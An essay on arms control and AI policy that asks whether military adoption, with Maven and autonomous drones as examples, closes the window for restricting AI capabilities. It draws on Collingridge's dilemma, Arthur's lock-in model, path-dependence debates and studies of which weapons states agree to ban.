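# How quickly military and civilian adoption closes the window for restricting AI capabilities

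## What it means for a capability to become too embedded to restrict

Governments have been limiting weapons by treaty, law and government order for about two centuries. A restriction is a binding limit of this sort on developing, possessing or using a capability. Many people who want restrictions on dangerous forms of artificial intelligence (AI) think the limits have to come before armed forces and economies depend on the technology, because afterwards nobody will agree to give it up.

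Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe a window for limiting autonomous systems in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a recent paper from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament. The window opens when the risks are visible enough to make governments act, and closes when the systems have become "so embedded in military doctrine" that no government could accept limits on them. Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it fights, and it shapes training, staffing and purchases. The paper is mainly concerned with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Wan and colleagues write that humanity "may be approaching" the window, so it may not have opened yet.

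Their essay came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and draws on a database of 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% of the treaties have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The essay reports no measure of how embedded each weapon was when states restricted it, so its claim about embedding is a conjecture added to the findings. The data fit a different window, which opened when undetected cheating could have been catastrophic for Cold War rivals and shut as trust between them collapsed. It depended on relations between states, and could have opened and shut in the same years regardless of what their armies had come to rely on.

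A window is the period in which a restriction is both conceivable and politically feasible. A restriction is early if governments adopt it before the capability is fielded or widely used, and late if they adopt it once the capability is fielded and in regular use.

### How a capability becomes embedded

At the research stage, a capability consists of some papers, some code, a few specialists and a grant. Restricting it means ending the funding and discouraging the specialists from continuing elsewhere, but it takes nothing away from soldiers. Once there is a prototype, a contractor wants to sell it and an office has a schedule to meet, so restriction means cancelling contracts. After a trial, it also means overruling people who have seen the prototype work.

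*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that hit a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. Trials of a capability can evidently take place in combat, and kill people, before any army has issued it as standard equipment.

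A weapon or system is fielded when it goes to units for real operations. After that, restricting it means taking it away from people who are using it, and either replacing it or leaving them without. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US military uses to analyse intelligence and manage the battlefield, is well past this point. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

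Around the time it is fielded, a system also needs a permanent line in the budget. Once it has one, the programme continues unless somebody cuts it, whereas an experimental programme ends unless somebody finds it new money. Legislators therefore have a real chance to stop a system at this point. In 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up the handover of Project Maven, the programme from which the Maven Smart System grew (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Judging by the user numbers four years later, Congress only delayed it.

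Doctrine and training adapt next. Schools teach the system, staffs shrink or grow to fit it, and planners assume it will be available. In November 2026 the Coast Guard put Maven into its updated Force Design plan, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. To restrict a capability at this stage, a government has to rewrite plans, retrain people, and perhaps revive older skills that nobody has practised for years.

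Finally, integration is how far other systems, procedures and people depend on a capability. Evidence on Maven suggests this kind of dependence. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. If the older systems are gone, removing Maven would mean restoring or replacing all of them at about the same time.

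Figures like these warrant some caution because they come from officials who have reason to present the system as a success, and because a headcount doesn't measure reliance. It counts an officer who opens the software once a month the same as a member of a targeting cell that can't work without it. The stages also overlap, and different services reach them at different times, so there is no single date on which the US military adopted Maven.

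### Three kinds of irreversibility

"Too embedded to restrict" can mean that a capability cannot be removed, that removing it costs too much, or that nobody with the power to remove it is willing to do so. These are technical, economic and political irreversibility, and people who argue about when the window for restriction closes tend to shift between them. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, made a similar point in 1980, when he wrote that early choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit" (quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026).

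Weapons hardware is rarely technically impossible to eliminate. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate missiles completely, and inspectors could check that they had. Knowledge is harder to eliminate. *Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test*, a study of nuclear waste, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible: people must be able to stop its further development and use, and they must be able to undo its unwanted consequences. A treaty on autonomous weapons might meet the first condition and fail the second, since it could halt purchases without erasing the knowledge of how to build the weapons. Software is also harder to eliminate than missiles because it is easy to copy and the copies are easy to hide.

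Nuclear negotiators have faced the opposite problem, how to make disarmament permanent, and they never agreed on how final a removal has to be. Mayhew and Sokov (2025), in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, conclude that irreversibility is a spectrum of possible end states from which the parties choose. International inspectors have long used the phrase "practically irrecoverable" for nuclear material without a formal definition, and attempts to write technical criteria for it failed. The United States and Russia also disagreed over whether their agreed methods of disposing of plutonium were truly irreversible, until the agreement was suspended in 2016. Mayhew and Sokov regard this as a technical dispute that the two sides might have resolved with continued political support.

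Economic irreversibility depends on switching costs, which are what users must still spend or give up to stop using a system or replace it. These should affect the decision to leave, unlike sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that nobody can recover and which in principle should be ignored. High enough switching costs produce lock-in, where a choice persists because leaving costs more than staying, even if another choice would have been better. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the QWERTY keyboard as a mild example and electricity as an extreme one, since doing away with electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting health care and trade.

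Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible when no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. They assume that a motivated group exists. The claim that adoption closes the window for restricting AI capabilities is mostly about political irreversibility, where no such group holds power or the people in power would act only if their rivals did too.

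The three kinds can occur separately. Deleting the targeting software from ten drones near Bakhmut would have cost almost nothing, but an army fighting for survival might well refuse. Its use would then be politically irreversible, even though the software was hardly embedded. Conversely, a government might pay heavily to remove a capability because it has decided that keeping it is worse. High switching costs presumably make political refusal more likely, but how much more has to be measured and can't be inferred from the size of those costs.

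### What exactly a government would restrict

The disruption a restriction causes also depends on its scope. The broadest restrictions cover a whole capability, such as all autonomous weapon systems, while narrower ones forbid one use and leave the underlying technology alone. In December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A ban limited to weapons aimed at people would let an army keep its autonomous defences against incoming missiles and most of the engineers, software and factories behind them.

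An order against one supplier's product is narrower still. If the Pentagon had to drop Palantir's software, it could look for another company's and continue analysing intelligence by machine. This is substitution, which means replacing a product with another that does the same job rather than giving up the capability. Substitution can be slow and expensive, but a government that manages it has shown only that it can change suppliers under pressure. That is weaker evidence than it may look that the government could do without the capability. So a capability may be too embedded to abolish while one use of it, or one maker's version, is still quite easy to forbid.

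### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies his shorter formulation to AI, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

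Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work. He defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. He looked for features that raise this cost in cases that included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. The warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

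Military software fits that list awkwardly because an army can roll out a program faster than it can build a reactor, and can in principle switch it off in an afternoon. Most of the control cost probably comes from the plans, habits and discarded older systems around the program, which makes it harder to identify and estimate.

Two of his other ideas carry over more easily. One is that competition, including competition between states, narrows the options people consider, until the rivals are all trying to perfect the same technology and nobody is exploring alternatives. He called the other the hedging circle. Energy planners, who worried only about building too little, forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to match. Consumers then used the extra supply, which seemed to prove the forecast right. Similarly, two armed forces could each buy autonomous weapons in case the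 other does, then cite each other's purchases as proof of the need.

Eguiluz and colleagues note that Collingridge didn't think his dilemma insurmountable. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring choices with low fixed costs, and he wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology was entrenched, even if that occasionally meant reversing deep commitments. Later critics object that his split between early and late is too simple, and that much of the useful steering happens in between. His dilemma describes control becoming more difficult over time. For a window to close, there must also be a level of difficulty beyond which governments in fact stop imposing restrictions, and the dilemma doesn't establish where that level lies or whether it exists.

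### What a measurable window would require

Measuring a window would require a start date, a closing date, and rules for identifying them that lead different people to roughly the same dates.

Even the start is hard to date. It could be the first working prototype, the first use in combat, or the moment when governments began to take the risk seriously. The first use in combat is uncertain because Castellanos-Jankiewicz can only call the strike near Bakhmut "probably" the first of its kind, and one of the press reports he relies on dates from June 2026, long after the event. The diplomatic record doesn't give a clear date either. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, counts thirteen years of UN talks without binding rules. The count is twelve if it starts in 2014, when the parties to the UN Convention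 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, began discussing autonomous weapons.

The closing date is harder to define because the definition can become circular. If a window counts as closed whenever governments fail to restrict a weapon, every failure confirms the theory and no case could count against it. The rule has to rely on something observable before the outcome of the attempt at restriction is known, such as a permanent budget line, a place in doctrine, or the retirement of the older system. Such markers can be years apart, as with Maven's budget fight in 2022 and the Coast Guard's plan in 2026. A rule for treaties would also have to specify whose adoption counts, since one major power may depend on a capability that another is still testing. A closed window might also reopen if a war ends or a cheaper alternative appears. Researchers have tried to quantify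 these factors, with mixed results.

The kind of weapon may also matter more than timing. In his book on the global governance of AI, Matthijs Maas discusses how far various military applications are "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant", terms that the review *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) highlights. Some weapons could be hard to regulate from the first prototype. Much may also depend on verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement.

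There are three competing views on how much timing matters. The first is that limits must come early, because each stage of adoption makes a restriction politically harder until no government will impose it. The second is that military value and verification matter more than timing, because states give up weapons they can do without if they can check that their rivals have done the same. The third is that restriction has to wait for visible harm, because before then governments have neither the public support to act nor a clear enough idea of what to forbid.

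## The case that restriction must come before adoption

People who want early restrictions argue that each year of use makes an AI capability harder to give up, even if a government could in principle still ban it in ten years. They also argue that each commitment to a capability encourages another. For example, an army that buys a system trains people to use it, and once they are trained, buying more of the same looks sensible.

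Restricting AI after adoption is harder partly because organisations adapt to using it. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economic historian Paul David (1994) compared the codes and information channels that organisations rely on to highly durable capital equipment. A headquarters that plans around intelligence sorted by AI develops report formats, a vocabulary and habits about who decides what. It would have to rebuild these if it lost the software, even though no budget lists them as assets.

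Economists use the term path dependence for cases where past choices keep shaping outcomes after the reasons for them have gone. In *Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert traces the world's most common railway gauge to horse-drawn coal carts at a few mines near Newcastle. None of the early equipment is in use today, but the gauge survives because railways almost never replace their track and trains at the same time, so each new part has to fit the old ones. Similarly, AI could stay in a command system long after the army has discarded the original software.

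Trained staff have a similar effect. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, which Puffert retells, typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it.

People can also lose the skills they would need to do without a technology. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to describe how this might happen with AI. Each person who stops checking a system's output saves time, and little goes wrong while others still check. If everyone reasons this way, the group ends up with lower standards of knowledge than its members would have chosen together. Hila thinks institutions can prevent this by setting norms for checking. In a military staff, that would mean keeping up manual practice while some people can still teach it.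 The argument is theoretical and does not establish how quickly a real staff loses its skills.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Collingridge's dilemma leaves open whether there is a threshold beyond which control fails. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model that produces such a threshold in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a paper he later developed into a well-known 1989 article.

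Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each picks whichever option has the higher payoff at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter of an option raises its value to later adopters by a fixed amount, r, because users learn from experience and makers improve the design. The payoffs below use the starting values that Puffert takes from the 1989 article.

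| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + r × earlier adopters of A | 8 + r × earlier adopters of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + r × earlier adopters of A | 10 + r × earlier adopters of B |

Suppose some people prefer working with AI and others prefer working without it, and each adopter makes an option worth r units more to the next person choosing. Someone who prefers working without AI gives up 2 units by using it, and will do so only if AI's lead in adopters, multiplied by r, exceeds 2. The lead must therefore exceed the strength of the preference divided by r, which is 20 if r is 0.1. Beyond that point both groups choose AI, so its lead can only grow and AI locks in. Working without AI locks in if it gets equally far ahead.

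Until then, everyone follows their own preference, so each adoption moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. The average number of steps in such a random walk is the square of the distance it has to cover. Here the lead has to reach 21 in either direction, which takes 441 adoptions on average. If r is 0.2, the threshold falls to 10, so the lead only has to reach 11, which takes 121 adoptions on average. Doubling the strength of the feedback therefore shortens the open period by almost three quarters.

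Outcomes vary widely around these averages. In the first case the standard deviation is about 360 adoptions, so someone who knew every payoff still couldn't predict precisely when lock-in would come. They also couldn't predict which option would win, because the odds are even when preferences are equally strong. If the people who prefer to work without AI had a preference twice as strong, worth 4 units, the chance of AI winning would fall to about one in three.

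After lock-in, the cost of turning back grows with the lead. Suppose r is 0.1 and A is 60 adopters ahead. That lead is worth 6 units to a newcomer. If the newcomer naturally prefers B, that preference offsets 2 of them, so a payment of just over 4 units is enough to make them choose B. At a lead of 100, it takes just over 8. A newcomer who naturally prefers A needs 4 units more in each case. Bringing the lead from 60 down to 20 would mean paying forty newcomers in a row a total of roughly 160 units. Starting from a lead of 30, half as large, it would take ten newcomers and roughly 25 units, less than a sixth as much.

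Arthur contrasts this with technologies whose payoff falls as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. In those cases, further adoption reduces the leader's advantage, and a small subsidy always has some effect. When payoffs rise with adoption, a small subsidy can tip the outcome early on but has no effect once one technology has locked in. That dependence on timing is the best theoretical support for the idea of a window for restriction.

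In Arthur's contest, both technologies improve as people adopt them. Working without AI probably improves much less with adoption, although manual training is easier to sustain when many units still want it. This difference strengthens the case for early restriction. If working without AI gained nothing from adoption, B's payoff would stay fixed, and with r at 0.1 everybody would choose A once 21 people had adopted it. That would take 42 arrivals on average instead of 441, and working without AI could never win.

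The model fits badly in other respects. Arthur assumes many independent adopters who can't postpone their choice. That fairly describes small firms or hospitals replacing their record systems, but a defence ministry can give thousands of units a capability, or take it away, with one order. He also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or manipulates their price, whereas companies own and promote most military AI. Finally, his adopters never give up a technology once they have chosen it. The payments in the example persuade newcomers to choose differently, while a restriction mostly has to deal with existing users.

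The feedback may also stop. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience level off, two competing technologies can both survive. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. Some military tasks might stay manual for similarly practical reasons.

### Why governments may not pay to leave

In Arthur's model a large enough payment always works, and he points out that big subsidies can drive out the dominant option. Banning that option has much the same effect as a very big subsidy for its rival. The model therefore explains why gentle inducements stop working, but not why a ban would stop working. To explain that, advocates of early restriction have to show that adoption also changes what governments are willing to do.

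People who argue that restriction must come before adoption can draw on the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, treated technologies as sociotechnical systems, in which political and economic arrangements matter as much as the machines. He used the term "technological momentum", also the title of a chapter he published in 1994, for what happens as these systems grow. Society can shape a young system fairly easily, but a large, mature one increasingly shapes the society around it. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, describes, among other examples, how large companies buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Once the companies have carried out the basic decisions, the system tends to keep going in the same direction.

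Defence suppliers also build political support by spreading their work across many electoral districts. A legislator who has doubts about a weapon may still vote for it to protect local jobs, but those jobs don't exist until a supplier opens a factory or software office in the district.

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, extended the economists' argument to politics. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the four features that in his view make politics especially prone to self-reinforcement, and finds them easy to recognise in the US Congress. First, political success usually depends on collective action, so a legislator who opposes a popular programme alone achieves nothing. Second, institutions are dense, so restricting a military system would also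 mean changing contracts, budget rules and staffing plans. Third, people in authority can use their position to increase their own power, for example by deciding whether alternatives get any money. Fourth, politics is complex and opaque. If ministers can't tell how well a classified targeting system works, its failures may never reduce support for it.

Pierson concludes that some courses of action "can be almost impossible to reverse", not that they usually are. Adoption also creates opponents of AI as well as defenders. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", entrepreneurs and workers whose livelihoods depend on the industry, that would defend its expansion. He thinks it equally plausible that people who lose jobs or autonomy to AI will organise against it, and that many of them will be skilled professionals who are good at organising.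 If he is right, wider civilian use could make some restrictions easier to pass. Military systems seem less likely to provoke such opposition, because the people they harm are mostly foreigners who can't vote.

Alliances also make adopted software harder to give up, in a way that no single government controls. A railway gains from using its neighbours' gauge because trains can run straight through, and Puffert reports that Spain has kept its own wider gauge largely because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Similarly, when armed forces share targeting data, a country that gave up the common software could be unable to fight alongside its partners, even if its own soldiers managed well without it.

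Fear of rivals is different because it can arise before adoption. Collingridge's hedging circle can begin before either side has fielded a weapon. Fielding mainly gives one side a lead. Before then, a ban requires both sides to forgo something they have never had. Afterwards, the state that is ahead has to surrender an advantage, and the state that is behind may want to catch up before it negotiates. Advocates of early limits see this sequence in the history of multiple-warhead missiles. Rivalry can therefore make a late restriction harder, but where the fear is strong from the start, an early one may fail too.

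### Acting early, and without the holdouts

Arms control researchers in Germany turned this reasoning into a doctrine called preventive arms control. In 2000 Götz Neuneck and Reinhard Mutz defined its aim as limiting, interrupting or ending the research and development that leads to a weapon, or prohibiting military operations that would use the results. The physicist Jürgen Altmann has applied it to military nanotechnology. The doctrine calls for intervening before any state has gained a significant advantage, so that no state has to give one up.

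Governments have rarely restricted a weapon before adopting it. The usual examples are the ban on blinding lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. The German arms control scholar Harald Müller gave a reason in 1996: planners won't give up a project before they can fully assess what the weapon could do. This complicates the case for early restriction. Governments lose least by stopping at the research stage, but that is also when the military has the least experience to temper its hopes for a weapon, so a promising prototype may be harder to give up than a fielded weapon that has disappointed its users.

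In their Uppsala essay on the window for limiting military AI, Wan and colleagues think the main obstacle is the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which lets the states most active in developing autonomous weapons block an agreement. They want willing states to negotiate without those states, as in the Oslo Process, which began in 2007 and produced a treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area.

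Unlike the CCW, the Oslo Process had states commit to a shared goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no single state had a veto, and included civil society groups alongside governments. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty on cluster munitions. They acknowledge that the United States, Russia and China didn't sign, and that Russia and Ukraine have both openly used the weapons since. But they argue that the treaty damaged the reputations of those who used them, and that standards "have a way of spreading" once they exist.

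This is a sensible way around a veto, but it is an odd example to use in support of acting before adoption. Armies had used cluster munitions for decades before 2007, so the Oslo treaty was a late restriction. It suggests that governments can ban a weapon they have long possessed, at least if they are willing to let the largest military powers stay out.

The absence of those powers matters more for AI than the number of signatures suggests. If the countries building autonomous weapons don't join, the treaty does nothing directly to stop their armed forces from becoming dependent on them. It might still influence those countries through their allies. If enough of a major power's partners refused to take part in operations with autonomous weapons, it would have to plan some operations without the weapons, and the need to operate with allies would then favour restriction. The cluster munitions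 treaty offers limited encouragement, since it expressly lets its members join military operations with states that still use the weapons.

### Is lock-in as common as the argument needs?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in happens much at all. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but argue that many of these effects do no harm and that others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They call an outcome inefficient only if people could have known that a better option was feasible, after counting the cost of switching, and still didn't take it. They found no convincing example of a market that had sustained such an error.

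Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare because an avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. In Arthur's second example, the payoff from A starts at 10 units and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Everyone who looks only at the next payoff chooses A, although B would yield more after more than thirty adoptions. After a hundred adoptions, the group has gained 1,450 units from A, when it could have had 1,750 from B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Adopters therefore need not get stuck with the worse technology if people can foresee the later payoffs and somebody owns the better one.

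They point to video recorders as a case where an early lead didn't last. Sony's Betamax had the US home market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with longer recording times, outsold Betamax within months, and was selling more than twice as many machines by mid-1979. QWERTY is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for a rival keyboard were dubious, and Puffert accepts their conclusion that switching would cost more than it was worth.

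Their objection matters for AI because a large number of users can mean either that people are trapped or that they like the product. If an army keeps an AI system because it performs better than anything else, then in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms nothing has gone wrong, and calling it lock-in obscures an ordinary disagreement about whether the benefits are worth the risks. Adoption figures can't distinguish the two cases. Showing lock-in would require evidence that users would prefer to be without the system if giving it up took no money or effort.

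But the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on works poorly for restrictions. Nobody owns a ban on autonomous weapons, so nobody can subsidise the first states to abstain and charge the later ones. Their standard of efficiency in principle includes losses to everyone, but the people a weapon endangers can seldom pay an army to give it up. An army could therefore make a choice that is excellent for itself even if the rest of the world would pay a good deal to reverse it.

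British railways are also a strong case of costly persistence. They kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's finding that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the wagons had many owners, the railways had to compensate any owner whose wagons they refused to carry, and the savings would come only after most of the old wagons had gone. The government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and the problem was soon solved.

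Like the nationalised railway, an army has one authority that can order everyone to change at once. That counts against the idea that AI will become impossible to remove from any single country's forces. Relations between states look more like the railway before nationalisation, with many owners, no one to compel them, and little benefit from changing until most have changed. If adoption does close the window for restriction, it may close first between countries.

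A further difficulty for the case is that an army's past spending shouldn't count against a ban. Suppose the army has spent $900 million on a targeting system that costs $50 million a year to run. Doing the same work by hand would cost $80 million a year, plus $200 million to retrain people. The $900 million is gone whatever the army does. A ban would therefore cost $200 million plus an extra $30 million a year, which is worth paying if the system is dangerous enough.

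Advocates of early restriction can accept all of this and use the same numbers to make their case. Before the army bought the system, it had people who could do the work by hand, so a ban would have saved it $900 million and cost it $30 million a year, leaving it better off for thirty years. Once the army has the system and has let those skills go, the same ban is expensive from the first day. This is true even if no one commits the sunk cost fallacy, though ministers who don't want to admit wasting $900 million will make the problem worse.

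David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, made a similar reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, objecting that they count an outcome as acceptable whenever escaping it would cost more than it gained. A different choice at the start might have avoided the escape costs altogether, so it can make sense to stay with an outcome that there was good reason to avoid. By lock-in, David meant that a system stays as it is until something outside changes it, not that it stays that way forever. For example, microwave transmission undermined the rules that had governed the US telephone industry.

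His advice to governments was more modest than a ban. They should try to delay commitments that are hard to undo until more is known, "preserving open options for a longer period than impatient market agents would wish". People go without the benefits while governments wait, so delay is worthwhile only if useful information is likely to arrive soon enough. For military AI, this seems to favour temporary limits, along with rules that maintain manual skills and older systems, over permanent bans on things that nobody yet understands. An armed force can safely wait only if it has some way of knowing that its rivals are waiting too.

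## The case that military value and verification matter more than timing

Some scholars of arms control think the stage of adoption explains little by itself. In their view, states restrict a weapon when they can manage without it and can verify that their rivals have given it up too. Both conditions may hold while the weapon is still a prototype, or only after it has been in service for fifty years. Adoption would then matter only if it made the weapon harder to do without or made it harder to verify that rivals had given it up.

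### Six traits of weapons that states agree to limit

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. He identified six traits that seem to affect whether states accept limits. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy later applied these traits to autonomous weapons in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*. The table summarises both analyses.

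| Trait | Past weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up weapons that win wars or reach protected enemies | Fast reactions and access to dangerous areas suggest resistance |
| Novelty | Mixed: states limited early chemical weapons but not early nuclear ones | Unclear |
| Deployment | States accept limits more readily before they field a weapon | Hard to judge, since armies already have some such systems |
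| Medical compatibility | Weapons usually escape limits if field hospitals can treat the wounds | Probably ordinary wounds, so no help to regulation |
| Disruptiveness | Attempts to stop weapons that upset the military order nearly always fail | Strong powers may want to keep them from weaker rivals |
| Notoriety | Public disapproval can overcome other obstacles | Many people object, but context changes their answers |

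Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most to whether states restrict it. He finds that weapons that states have widely acquired, fielded and built into their operations are "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof", and that states sometimes accept rules on how to use such weapons even when they refuse to ban them. He recommends patience, because campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and took decades to produce treaties, which the states that had invested most in the weapons still resist.

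He is also cautious about drawing conclusions from early bans, and calls the link between non-deployment and tolerance of regulation "tenuous". States are unlikely to build weapons that obviously break the laws of war, so an early ban may succeed mainly because few armies wanted the weapon. Deployment can also help a later ban, if people see what the weapon does and turn against it.

Watts's six traits can't be combined mechanically into a forecast, because he gives no weights for them and concedes that politics, culture or religion may outweigh them all. He takes disruptiveness as a sign that regulation will fail, because weapons that threaten the leading powers have nearly always reached the battlefield anyway. Reeves and colleagues cite him for almost the opposite, that strong powers have been willing to regulate weapons that threaten their position. Both could be right, since states may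 want a ban they can't enforce.

In a follow-up, *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) judged that states were unlikely to agree to specific limits on such weapons in the immediate future, especially because it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. Experience could settle that question either way.

### Why some bans succeed

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) compared nine kinds of weapon or warfare and found eight traits that seem to help explain which bans states have both adopted and largely obeyed. Four concern the weapon itself: it causes needless suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, works poorly, or does a job that armies can do another way. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier regulation of something similar, public pressure, and enough commitment from states.

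Most of the failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that could do things nothing else could at the time. Crootof doesn't treat this as a strict rule, because chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations and the ban on them is still one of the more effective. But the pattern does suggest another explanation for the early ban on blinding lasers. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

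With nine cases and eight traits, an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but that is close to saying that bans succeed when states want them to. The two traits of failed bans are more informative, because an analyst can at least try to assess a weapon's usefulness before negotiations start.

In her judgement, only public pressure clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Several armies already had systems that met her definition in 2015, and some did jobs that people were too slow to do. She thought this made a ban much less likely. It also weakened the legal case for a ban, since it is hard to call a whole class of weapons inherently unlawful when armies are using some of them lawfully and few people object. She therefore recommended regulating their use rather than banning them, and doing so soon, because "the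 window of opportunity is closing".

In Crootof's analysis, then, timing matters through usefulness and legal precedent. Her point about alternatives suggests that timing also matters because armies retire older ways of doing a job. Each time one does, as the Pentagon reportedly did with the systems that Maven replaced, the claim that only the new system can do the job becomes more accurate.

### Working through a ban on drone swarms

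Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) groups the factors that affect arms control under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's perceived military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of destabilising relations between states. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many states have to take part. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than chemical weapons, but only chemical weapons are widely renounced, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to the greater military value of nuclear weapons.

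Verification matters because restraint is usually mutual. James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led the other to respond in kind.

They briefly discuss swarms of small drones that attack people, a useful test of the whole scheme. Their military value is probably high, since the drones are cheap and could keep fighting after jamming cuts them off from their operators. Their horribleness could be high too, because one error in recognising targets might be repeated across the swarm. Peaceful states might think a ban desirable on balance, but an army short of soldiers probably wouldn't.

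A ban would also need a clear rule. "No autonomous swarms" leaves open how many drones make a swarm and how closely a person has to supervise them. A country could break the ban by accident, for example if a drone lost contact with its operator and carried on with an attack. Verification seems even harder, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

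The number of parties is also a problem. Reeves and colleagues cite a report that the armed group ISIS carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria in 2017, partly with commercial equipment. Those drones weren't autonomous swarms, but their use suggests that a treaty among a few major powers wouldn't be enough.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding the software problem by prohibiting all armed small drones, whatever controls them. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile, because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. The broader rule is clearer and easier to verify, but armies would have to give up much more because it would also ban drones that people fly by remote control.

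Timing still affects this trade-off because the more ordinary drones armies buy, the more they would have to give up under the broad ban, even if nobody has yet fielded an autonomous swarm. Lamberth and Scharre themselves expect AI applications to be harder to regulate once armed forces have integrated them. A narrow ban might let armies keep more of their drones, but only if someone finds a way to verify compliance.

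### When inspection reveals too much

In *Dual Use Deception*, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to explain why verification problems defeat some agreements and not others. Almost all military technology has civilian counterparts, and they argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

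They judge distinguishability by whether the military version looks different, whether its development follows a separate path, whether its users deploy it differently, and how long conversion takes. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside and account for the material.

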